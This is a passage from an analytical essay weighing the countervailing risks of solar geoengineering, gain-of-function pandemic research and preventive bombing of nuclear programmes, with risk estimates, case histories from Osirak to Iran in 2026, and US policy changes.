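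Nobody knows the true share, because there is almost no research on how a collapsed society would cope with rapid warming. The calculation also leaves out some effects that count in favour of cooling. A society that had avoided decades of climate damage might be stronger when disaster struck, or less likely to collapse. Fear of termination might also push governments to cut emissions faster.

Cutting emissions comes closest to a risk-superior option here, since it reduces both climate change and the warming that aerosols would need to offset. But Baum and colleagues mention that costly cuts might weaken the economy and leave society more vulnerable to other shocks. If governments do use aerosols, they could limit the danger by offsetting less warming and spreading the equipment across many regions. Self-sufficient communities in remote places would help people survive a double catastrophe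 and many other disasters.

### Who would control the cooling

Halstead considers conflict between states a harder problem than termination. The cooling would have to last for decades, perhaps a century, to be useful, and governments would have to agree on it throughout. Its effects would vary by region, and people in a country that suffered a drought or a flood might blame the spraying whether or not it was responsible. Halstead finds the risk of conflict very difficult to quantify. He concludes that there is a tentative case for research, beginning with governance and security.

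A more familiar worry is that somebody might start cooling the planet alone. Because the cooling is cheap, whoever wants it most could impose it on everybody else, an example of the unilateralist's curse. Baum and colleagues mention a scenario in which Tuvalu, a low-lying island state, starts spraying aerosols to save itself from the rising sea, perhaps with a billionaire's money.

Halstead thinks this risk is overstated too, and Horton and colleagues give good reasons to agree, at least for a large and rapid programme. Aerospace companies depend so heavily on their governments that they would be very unlikely to build the aircraft against their wishes. A country would also need airbases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres and enough power to resist foreign pressure. Horton and colleagues conclude that only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition.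 The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (November 2026) likewise reported that rogue players were unlikely to take control.

This makes a reckless billionaire less of a concern but leaves the decision largely to two nuclear-armed rivals. Horton and colleagues say it is impossible to know in the abstract whether either could stop the other, and that a dispute could be very dangerous. A state that objected might try to cancel the cooling, for instance by warming the planet or neutralising the particles. In *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means* (2018), Parker, Horton and Keith thought this ability might deter a country from acting alone but could also be destabilising.

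Recent simulations suggest that governments would find it hard to agree on rules for aerosol injection. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded three two-day crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that the players failed to agree on rules in all three. Sovereignty and strategic rivalry mattered more in the negotiations than the climate did, and players often ignored the scientists. Three role-playing exercises cannot predict what real governments would do, but governments have not reached agreement so far either. Lazard reports that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on reflecting sunlight and adopted neither.

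### Research in late 2026

Nobody is yet cooling the planet on a large scale, but research is growing. ARIA has a £56.8 million programme on both the science and the question of who should decide. In October 2025 an American-Israeli company, Stardust Solutions, raised $60 million to develop its own reflective particles, according to the website Live in the Future. Governments and philanthropies spent about $8 million on aerosol injection in 2018 and at most $20–30 million a year more recently, according to the same site. If those figures are right, Stardust raised more in one round than these funders together spend in a year. Its particles are calcium carbonate rather than sulphate, and Horton and colleagues consider solid particles more scientifically uncertain than sulphate.

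Opinion remains divided. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a meeting in Reykjavik in October, where more than 250 people discussed deliberately intervening in the climate. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding for such work. Between 2024 and 2026, many American state legislatures considered bills to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and use, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026).

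Basic scientific questions also remain open. In *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, Roberts (2026) and Dakota Gruener of Reflective, an organisation that studies the technology, discussed a factor-of-two disagreement on basic aerosol physics. In September 2026 Reflective published a plan of 45 research activities. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) presented it as a way to find out whether anyone could ever use aerosols responsibly. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* divides the work into phases.

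| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Study existing evidence | 2–3 years | $30–75 million |
| Small outdoor experiments | 4–8 years | $70–150 million |
| Test how aerosols spread around the globe | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion |
| Begin cooling and monitor the effects | Ongoing | Not yet estimated |

The first three phases would cost between $370 million and about $1.4 billion in total. The higher figure is about a ninth of the annual cost that Parker and Irvine assumed for a very large programme. Reflective estimates that the global tests would remove about 66% of the uncertainty about how well the aerosols cool. Some of the remaining uncertainty could be resolved only in the last phase, after the cooling had begun.

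## Research on dangerous viruses to prepare for pandemics

Research on dangerous viruses could itself cause a catastrophe, whereas most of the danger from stratospheric aerosols would come from using them on a large scale. To prepare for the next natural pandemic, scientists collect unknown viruses from wild animals and sometimes alter viruses to learn whether they could spread among people. But a virus could infect a laboratory worker and escape, or somebody could use published results to make a weapon. The target risk is a natural pandemic, and the countervailing risk is a pandemic that people cause. In Graham and Wiener's scheme, this is a risk offset.

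The modern dispute began in 2011 with H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan separately produced versions that could spread between mammals. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, they wanted to find genetic warning signs that health officials could look for in nature. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that an American advisory board recommended against publishing their papers. Influenza researchers then announced a 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted more than eight months. The results came out in 2012.

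People usually call these experiments "gain-of-function" research, although the term also covers a lot of harmless work.

### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated the average number of deaths to expect from one laboratory doing this research for a year. The estimate started from American records of accidents with dangerous pathogens, which showed four infections among workers at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory-year. Simple models gave a 5% to 60% chance that such an infection would spread around the world. The remaining inputs came from past influenza pandemics and the death rate of H5N1.

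| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that an infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| **Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year** | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Share of the world's 7 billion people infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| **Deaths in a pandemic** | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| **Expected deaths per laboratory-year** | 1,700 | 1.9 million |

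They rounded the result to between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. These figures are averages, since nobody would die in almost every year but millions would very occasionally. (Their figure of 2 million deaths in the mildest pandemic looks like a slip, because only a figure near 17 million fits their inputs and total.) Records from one US institute gave a higher infection rate, about one per 100 full-time worker-years, and between 10,000 and over 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

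Lipsitch and Inglesby offered these figures as an illustration and listed reasons why they might be too high or too low. Laboratories doing this work often take extra precautions, and a virus that spreads between animals might not spread between people. But some countries have laxer safety standards than the United States.

### Fouchier's estimate

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), used the same American records and the same kind of multiplication to conclude that an infection in his own laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. If both estimates assume a 60% chance of spread, they differ by a factor of about 40 million. The gap comes from seven changes, which Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed in their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

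| Fouchier's change | Lowers the risk by a factor of about | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses (there were none), and counts by worker | 14 | Nobody has shown that virus laboratories have fewer accidents |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 | The accident records already include many vaccinated workers |
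| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | The records already include prompt treatment too |
| Treated, vaccinated workers give off less virus | 100 | Clinical data suggest a factor of 5 to 8 at best |
| Quarantine | 100 | It works only if somebody notices the infection in time |
| The virus spreads less well than a pandemic strain | 2 | This may not hold for future experiments |

The first change involves a statistical mistake. Fouchier used 1/N as the upper limit on the accident rate after N years without an accident, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/N. For 2,044 laboratory-years, 3/N is about 0.15%, close to the original 0.2%. Excluding the years from laboratories that worked at other safety levels or only with bacteria would raise the limit further.

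More seriously, nearly all of these safeguards protect people inside Fouchier's laboratory. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff took dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe. Sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff in the original laboratory don't protect anyone who receives such a sample elsewhere. Suppose the chance of a mix-up that infects an unprepared person is only 1 in 100,000 per year. Even with the lowest chance of spread, 5%, the annual risk of a pandemic would be 1 in 2 million, more than 16,000 times Fouchier's highest figure.

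Fouchier is right that an average for American laboratories probably overstates the danger in one of the world's most careful ones, and his critics agreed that assessors should give some credit for extra precautions. He also doubted that H5N1 kills 60% of the people it infects, since mild cases often go unrecorded. But his overall risk estimate is credible only if every way the safeguards could fail is extremely rare. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more likely to contain the true risk, at least for typical laboratories, but it is too wide to settle much. Many catastrophic risks raise the same problem of how to decide when estimates differ this much.

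Fouchier also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. If so, the experiments are safer but also less useful for predicting which natural viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that he could not use this uncertainty to lower his estimate of the risks without also lowering his estimate of the benefits.

### The 2016 assessment and the missing benefits

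The US government commissioned a much fuller study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, completed in 2016. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a pandemic. It judged deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, so including both doubles the risk. If a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, the worldwide risk is four times that, or between 0.016% and 0.8% per year. Over a century of research at the same scale, the chance of at least one such pandemic would be between 1.6% and 55%.

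Gryphon could calculate the risks from accident records and disease models, but it could assess the benefits only qualitatively. The value of an experiment depends on what scientists find, whether they could have found it another way, and whether anyone acts on it. To get around part of this difficulty, Lipsitch and Inglesby suggested that funders compare gain-of-function research with whatever else the same money could buy, since they already choose between projects whose results they cannot foresee. Safer experiments can also produce unforeseen discoveries, so the chance of such discoveries does not favour either option.

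*Influenza gain-of-function experiments* describes how findings from this research helped officials choose viruses for vaccines. The CDC also sent teams to Cambodia after finding some of the genetic warning signs there. But nobody knows whether those signs improved the decisions, because scientists have never identified a pandemic strain before its pandemic. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) argued in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the expected benefits had yet to appear.

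By 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. Fouchier counts about one natural influenza pandemic every 30 years, or a 3.3% chance per year. If natural and accidental pandemics are equally severe, the research would have to prevent the following share of natural ones to break even on the net-risk test.

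| Source of the risk estimate | Pandemics caused by research, chance per year | Share of natural pandemics it must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, for 14 laboratories | 0.14–1.4% | 4–42% |
| Gryphon, extended to misuse and the whole world | 0.016–0.8% | 0.5–24% |
| Fouchier, for 14 laboratories | Practically zero | Practically none |

Lives saved by faster vaccines in pandemics that still happened could count toward this share. But 4% would be a large share for research that has not clearly prevented any pandemics, while 0.5% is at least conceivable.

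### The influenza of 1977

A measure against disease has probably caused a pandemic at least once. H1N1 influenza disappeared from people in 1957, but it reappeared in northeast China in May 1977 and soon spread around the world. It mostly infected people under 21 and was usually mild. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 1977 virus closely matched strains from 1949 and 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it spreads, so somebody had almost certainly kept the virus in storage.

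Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, considered three explanations for H1N1's return in 1977: a laboratory accident, an escape from a trial of a live vaccine, and deliberate release as a weapon. They thought the evidence could not show which was correct. A vaccine trial fits the evidence well, because many samples had a trait typical of weakened vaccine strains and an outbreak at Fort Dix, an American army base, had revived interest in H1N1 vaccines the year before. Brewminate's *An Accidental Virus Release and the Russian Flu in 1977* quotes the virologist Peter Palese, who in 2004 attributed the virus's return to trials on several thousand military recruits in the Far East.

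Rozo and Gronvall concluded that the episode had limited relevance to gain-of-function experiments, and Fouchier added that influenza laboratories in 1977 had far weaker containment than his. Both points are fair, but if a vaccine trial was the source, the episode is even better evidence that a countermeasure can backfire, because fear of a pandemic that never came would have led to a real one.

Smaller accidents are common enough to show that 1977 was not a freak event. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. They include the 1955 Cutter incident, in which an American company distributed about 120,000 doses of polio vaccine containing live virus. The incident left 164 people severely paralysed and killed 10. The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed, so that pandemic is not firm evidence for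 either side.

### Hunting for unknown viruses

Collecting viruses from wildlife raises a similar problem even if nobody alters them. Field workers can catch the viruses they are looking for, and laboratories then have to store the samples safely. If scientists also publish a list of the viruses most likely to spread among people, it warns health officials, but an attacker could use it to choose a virus.

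The US government has repeatedly started and stopped funding this research. It ended PREDICT, a $200 million programme, in October 2019, just before COVID-19 appeared. In 2020 the National Institutes of Health started a new research network with about $82 million over five years (Los Angeles Times, *Trump administration restarts disease research after backlash*, 2020). The US Agency for International Development launched the $125 million DEEP VZN programme in 2021 to find thousands of unknown viruses, but ended it in 2023 after critics objected to the dangers.

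In June 2025, NIH terminated its network for studying emerging diseases, calling it "unsafe." Congress made the agency revive the network for at least another year, but it is not allowed to search for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Researchers object that this restriction conflicts with the network's purpose. One of the network's projects had studied how diseases pass from animals to people near the Congo and Amazon forests, GHTC reports. Testing people who live near these forests would preserve some of the early warning without creating a large collection of unknown viruses.

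### American rules since 2014

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, which may have affected 18 NIH projects. The Verge Today (2017) reported that NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added a review by a government panel. Broader rules announced in May 2024 were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, giving officials 120 days to revise or replace them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might be dangerous. Reason (2025) reported that the 120-day deadline passed without a new policy.

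The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released in July, replaces the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work with a substantial risk of both making a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways and seriously damaging society. The seven ways include helping the agent spread more easily or resist treatment. If it is unclear whether a project meets this definition, an independent panel must review it before an agency can fund it. The policy does not ban privately funded research or most work done purely on computers. Banning privately funded research would require a new law.

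Agencies had until mid-November to publish detailed guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the affected projects on hold until the agency's own requirements are ready.

The ban also creates a trade-off. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities rather than risk prohibiting useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Even Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thought the vague wording could make the policy anything from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The work might also move to countries with weaker safety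 standards, since the policy encourages other governments to stop it but cannot force them to.

### Mirror life

The policy also covers creating "mirror organisms", which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known organisms use the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked toward making mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators could control them. The scientists called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe.

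Delaying research on mirror bacteria does less harm than delaying research on influenza. Nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium when the scientists issued their warning, and no natural mirror disease threatens people. Mirror molecules might be useful as longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without living mirror organisms. The scientists therefore supported continued work on the molecules, which keeps most of the expected benefit and avoids the most serious risk.

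### Broad defences as risk-superior options

In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appeal to the Nuremberg Code, a set of ethical rules for medical research. They interpret it to mean that scientists may risk human lives only if the benefits are large enough and can't be obtained by safer means. Safer ways to protect people from pandemics include clean indoor air, wastewater monitoring and protective equipment. These can work against a natural virus, an escaped one or a weapon, and none of them requires anyone to create or collect a dangerous virus. A government can therefore pay for them without first deciding whether Fouchier's figures are right.

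Ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling can disinfect the air in a room. Escombe and colleagues tested them in 2009 by passing air from a tuberculosis ward in Lima to guinea pigs on the hospital roof. The lamps reduced the share of animals infected from 35% to 9.5%. Tuberculosis is a bacterial disease, and results in guinea pigs may not match those in people, but the lamps work by damaging genetic material, which viruses also have. Some newer lamps produce a little ozone, so they need good ventilation.

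The best evidence on masks in the community comes from a trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages during the COVID-19 pandemic. Abaluck and colleagues (2022) found that handing out and promoting masks raised the share of people wearing them from 13% to 42%. In villages that received surgical masks, confirmed cases with symptoms fell by about 11%, a modest effect, though more than half the villagers still wore no mask. Tight-fitting respirators filter air better than surgical masks, but trials among health workers have not consistently found that they prevent more infections, possibly because workers take them off. Stockpiled respirators would help most in a severe pandemic, when essential workers would have a strong reason to keep them on.

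Wastewater can reveal an outbreak before doctors notice it. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before any case of paralysis had appeared there, and the authorities offered extra vaccinations to children aged one to nine. Tests for polio work because scientists know what to look for. To find an unknown virus, they have to sequence large amounts of genetic material from sewage and look for anything new that is becoming more common. This is more expensive and may not detect a virus until many people have it.

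## Bombing nuclear programmes to stop the spread of nuclear weapons

A government that fears a rival's nuclear programme can try to destroy it by bombing. The target risk is that the rival builds a nuclear weapon and a nuclear war follows. The countervailing risks are that the bombing starts a war and that the rival tries harder to build a nuclear weapon in secret. If bombing drove a country to build a nuclear weapon, that would be a risk offset, because the bombing would have caused what it was meant to prevent, as would happen if a laboratory preparing for pandemics started one.

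One more nuclear-armed state would not itself be a global catastrophe, but it could create another way for a nuclear war to start. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes a long dispute over whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes war more likely or deters it. If the spread mainly deters war, bombing a nuclear programme has little benefit to weigh against its risks.

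Nearly all attacks on nuclear programmes are preventive strikes, which aim to stop a threat that may arise later. A pre-emptive strike hits an enemy who is about to attack, for example by destroying missiles while their crews prepare to launch them. The difference matters in law and ethics, and it also changes the comparison of risks, because a preventive attacker risks a war now to avoid a danger that might never arise, while a pre-emptive attacker expects a war anyway and wants to fight it on better terms.

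Governments tend to blur the distinction. Defenders of Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor called it pre-emptive, although the reactor was not yet running. In 2026 President Trump justified attacking Iran by saying its nuclear programme was an imminent threat, but he gave no evidence for this, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026).

### What a strike can change

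A strike can affect the risk of nuclear war in several ways:

- The time to a bomb. Losing a reactor or an enrichment plant can cost a country months or years, depending on how easily it can rebuild.
- The wish for a bomb. An attack may persuade leaders that a bomb is too costly to pursue, or that only a bomb will prevent the next attack.
- What inspectors can see. A government that has lost a declared site has a reason to hide the next one.
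- The chance of war. The victim may retaliate, and other countries may join in.
- What other states conclude. A raid may discourage another country from seeking a bomb, or teach it to work faster and dig deeper.

A longer path to a bomb and a stronger wish for one can cancel out. The chance that a country gets a bomb within some period is

P(bomb) = P(its leaders decide to build one) × P(they succeed if they try)

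Suppose there is a 30% chance that a country's leaders will decide to build a bomb and an 80% chance that they would succeed if they tried, so the chance of a bomb is 24%. A strike that cut the chance of success to 40% but raised the chance of an attempt to 70% would increase the chance of a bomb to 28%. If the chance of an attempt rose only to 60%, the chance of a bomb would stay at 24%, because the strike would have halved the chance of success and doubled the chance of an attempt. This calculation leaves out any war that the strike starts.

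### The raid on Osirak

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the mid-1970s it asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it Osirak, a research reactor that was much less efficient at making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, still called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon" (Reiter, 2005, *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*).

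Israel tried diplomacy and sabotage before it attacked. Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* recounts how a bomb damaged the reactor's core in 1979 while the core was in a French port. Iranian jets hit the site in September 1980, at the start of the Iran–Iraq War, but did little damage. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the unfinished reactor in less than two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

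Many politicians came to see the raid as a triumph. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, thought it had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. The Wilson Center, an American research institute quoted in the BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War*, put the delay at three to four years. Iraq had no nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990 or when an American-led coalition drove it out in 1991. UN inspectors then dismantled its programme, so even a short delay might have been enough to keep Iraq from building a bomb.

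Reiter doubts that the reactor would have given Iraq a bomb in time. Estimates of how much plutonium it could make varied widely. The table's last column shows how long the reactor would take at each rate to make 5 kilograms, the minimum for a very advanced bomb, though Iraq might have needed more.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
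| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7–8 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

All these figures assume that nobody stopped the work. French technicians were at the site every day, and making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used extra fuel, which only France supplied. Some critics thought Iraq could shut the inspectors out, as it had for a few months in 1980, saying that Iranian bombing had made the site unsafe. But some French technicians stayed during those months, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

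France also had something close to a risk-superior option, a fuel it had developed called Caramel. Caramel was enriched to 7%, and it could run the reactor but was useless as bomb material. Iraq refused it at first, and in 1980 France delivered about 12 kilograms of fuel enriched to 93%. Six months after the raid, France decided that any future fuel would be Caramel. Nobody knows whether it would have insisted on this if Israel had not attacked.

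After the raid, Saddam freed the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the treaty so that inspectors could confirm the loss of Osirak, while working in secret elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their buildings.

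*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used several new Iraqi sources and concluded that the raid had mixed effects. The raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but it also pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. A decade later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and plans for 1,000 more. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

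Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about how far Iraq had moved toward a bomb before the raid. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build one in December 1979. His source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a physicist whom other Iraqi insiders accused of exaggerating, so Braut-Hegghammer's account seems more reliable on this point. Both agree that the effort grew after the attack. American officials saw this danger early. In a classified State Department assessment, described in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), they wrote that the raid might have done more harm than good and that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors.

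The raid was probably not the only reason for the growth, since Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran. The slower route did matter. Tamsett argues that Iraq failed to get a bomb by 1991 because enrichment was too hard for it. But Reiter points out that Iraqi scientists had not yet solved several problems of bomb design, which would have delayed them whether they used plutonium or enriched uranium. If so, the lack of an Iraqi bomb in 1991 is weak evidence that the raid worked. The programme ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost, which Israel could not have counted on in 1981.

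### Syria in 2007 and the wider record

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel had first asked the United States to do it, but President George W. Bush feared the political consequences of bombing a country without warning. Few governments complained about the strike. Syria bulldozed the ruins and is not known to have resumed its weapons programme.

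Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, offers a possible explanation for the difference between Iraq and Syria. A country with very little nuclear industry may decide that starting again is too expensive, and may not find another supplier. A country that already knows how to make its own bomb material can rebuild faster, and its leaders have more invested in the programme. Attacks on countries between these extremes have less predictable results. Syria fits the pattern because it had one reactor and depended on North Korea, but the civil war that broke out there in 2011 gave it other reasons not to try again.

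*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target countries' progress towards a bomb. Peacetime attacks caused fairly modest delays. Wartime attacks caused less delay, because the attackers often missed their targets or did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, American bombers left some Iraqi facilities untouched because nobody in Washington knew they existed.

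In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. Both countries had concentrated their work at one main site and relied on foreign suppliers. An attack could scare suppliers away, as when France declined to rebuild Osirak. They warned that Iran, by contrast, had scattered its facilities, might have secret ones, and had enough trained people to rebuild without much outside help.

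Kreps and Fuhrmann also noted that attacks worked best long before a country was close to a bomb, but that this is when they are hardest to justify under international law and when the attacker is least sure that the country would ever have built one.

Two raids by the same country are very little evidence, and delay is a narrow measure of success, since the Osirak raid can count as a delay even if it strengthened Iraq's wish for a bomb. The two Israeli raids also don't show that such attacks rarely start wars, because governments have sometimes held back from the most dangerous ones. According to Fuhrmann, Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. In 1994 American officials considered bombing North Korea's reactor, but an American general warned that the North would respond by invading the South. A diplomatic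 agreement ended that crisis for a time, but North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, examined every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It found, however, that fear of retaliation did not generally stop governments from attacking. They were influenced more by whether they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive. Selection of low-risk targets is therefore a smaller problem for the record as a whole, but the finding also means that a frightened government may attack even when the risk of war is high.

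### The decision not to attack China

In the early 1960s many American officials found communist China more alarming than Saddam's Iraq would later seem. President Kennedy worried that China would behave more aggressively once it had the bomb. His government discussed using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese nuclear sites, or sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. After Kennedy died in November 1963, Lyndon Johnson's government decided not to attack, partly because of the likely military consequences. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

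The worst fears about a nuclear-armed China have not come true. China has never used a nuclear weapon, even during its border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969 and its war with Vietnam in 1979. An American attack in 1964 might have started a war with the world's most populous country to prevent a nuclear attack that has not happened in the 62 years since.

But one good outcome cannot show that the risk was small. If China's bomb had added a 1% chance of nuclear war every year, the chance of getting through 62 years without one would still have been 0.99⁶², or about 54%. China's programme also created a new danger of preventive war, and the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites during the 1969 clashes. India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan followed in 1998. The decision still looks right, since the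 war it avoided would have been immediate and probably very large, but it was a gamble and its full consequences are not yet known.

### Iran since June 2025

By 2025 Iran was much closer to a bomb than Iraq or Syria had been when Israel attacked them. The IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. It limited its nuclear work under an agreement in 2015. Fields notes that the IAEA was still certifying Iran's compliance when the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran later went well beyond the agreement's limits and built up about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

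Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type of atom that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. In natural uranium, only about 7 atoms in 1,000 are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 988 of the other 993 to reach 60%, and only about four more to reach 90%, the usual level for weapons. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said Iran's stockpile would be enough for up to ten bombs.

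Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 21 June. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, as well as facilities at Isfahan for turning uranium into metal. Israel also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists, according to *Twice Bombed, Still Nuclear* (Gerami, 2026).

At least some of the uranium survived the attacks. Iran kept it in canisters about the size of a scuba tank, and told the IAEA during the war that it had taken special measures to protect its nuclear material. Some of the uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan that were too deep for any American conventional bomb to reach, so the United States hit the entrances. In March 2026, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi estimated that a little over 200 kilograms was there. The rest may be in the ruins of Natanz or Fordow, or Iran may have moved it.

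Talks in February 2026 failed to produce a deal, though Omani mediators reported that Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Iran struck bases and data centres in the Gulf, and it gave no warning before hitting the bases, which were in several states, as it had before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar in 2025. Reuters (2026) reported in June that the war had killed thousands and disrupted energy markets.

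The war had aims beyond preventing an Iranian bomb. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* lists Iran's missiles, navy and armed allies among the targets, along with regime change. Iran and Israel had also been attacking each other, directly or through allies, since 2023. So not all the deaths can be attributed to the effort to prevent an Iranian bomb, but fear of that bomb was one of the main reasons both attacking governments gave.

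On 17 June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a framework to end the war. Iran repeated its promise not to develop nuclear weapons, and the two sides gave themselves an extendable 60 days to negotiate a nuclear deal. Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Vice-President JD Vance wanted more from a final deal, including an end to all enrichment (Iran International (2026)). By 21 November the talks had stalled over the uranium, and mediators were warning of renewed conflict, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

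According to the IAEA's report of 13 November, inspectors had not been able to verify Iran's stockpile for 17 months, although they should normally check such highly enriched uranium every month. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the only site they had inspected since the first attack was the Bushehr power station. The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any uranium (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

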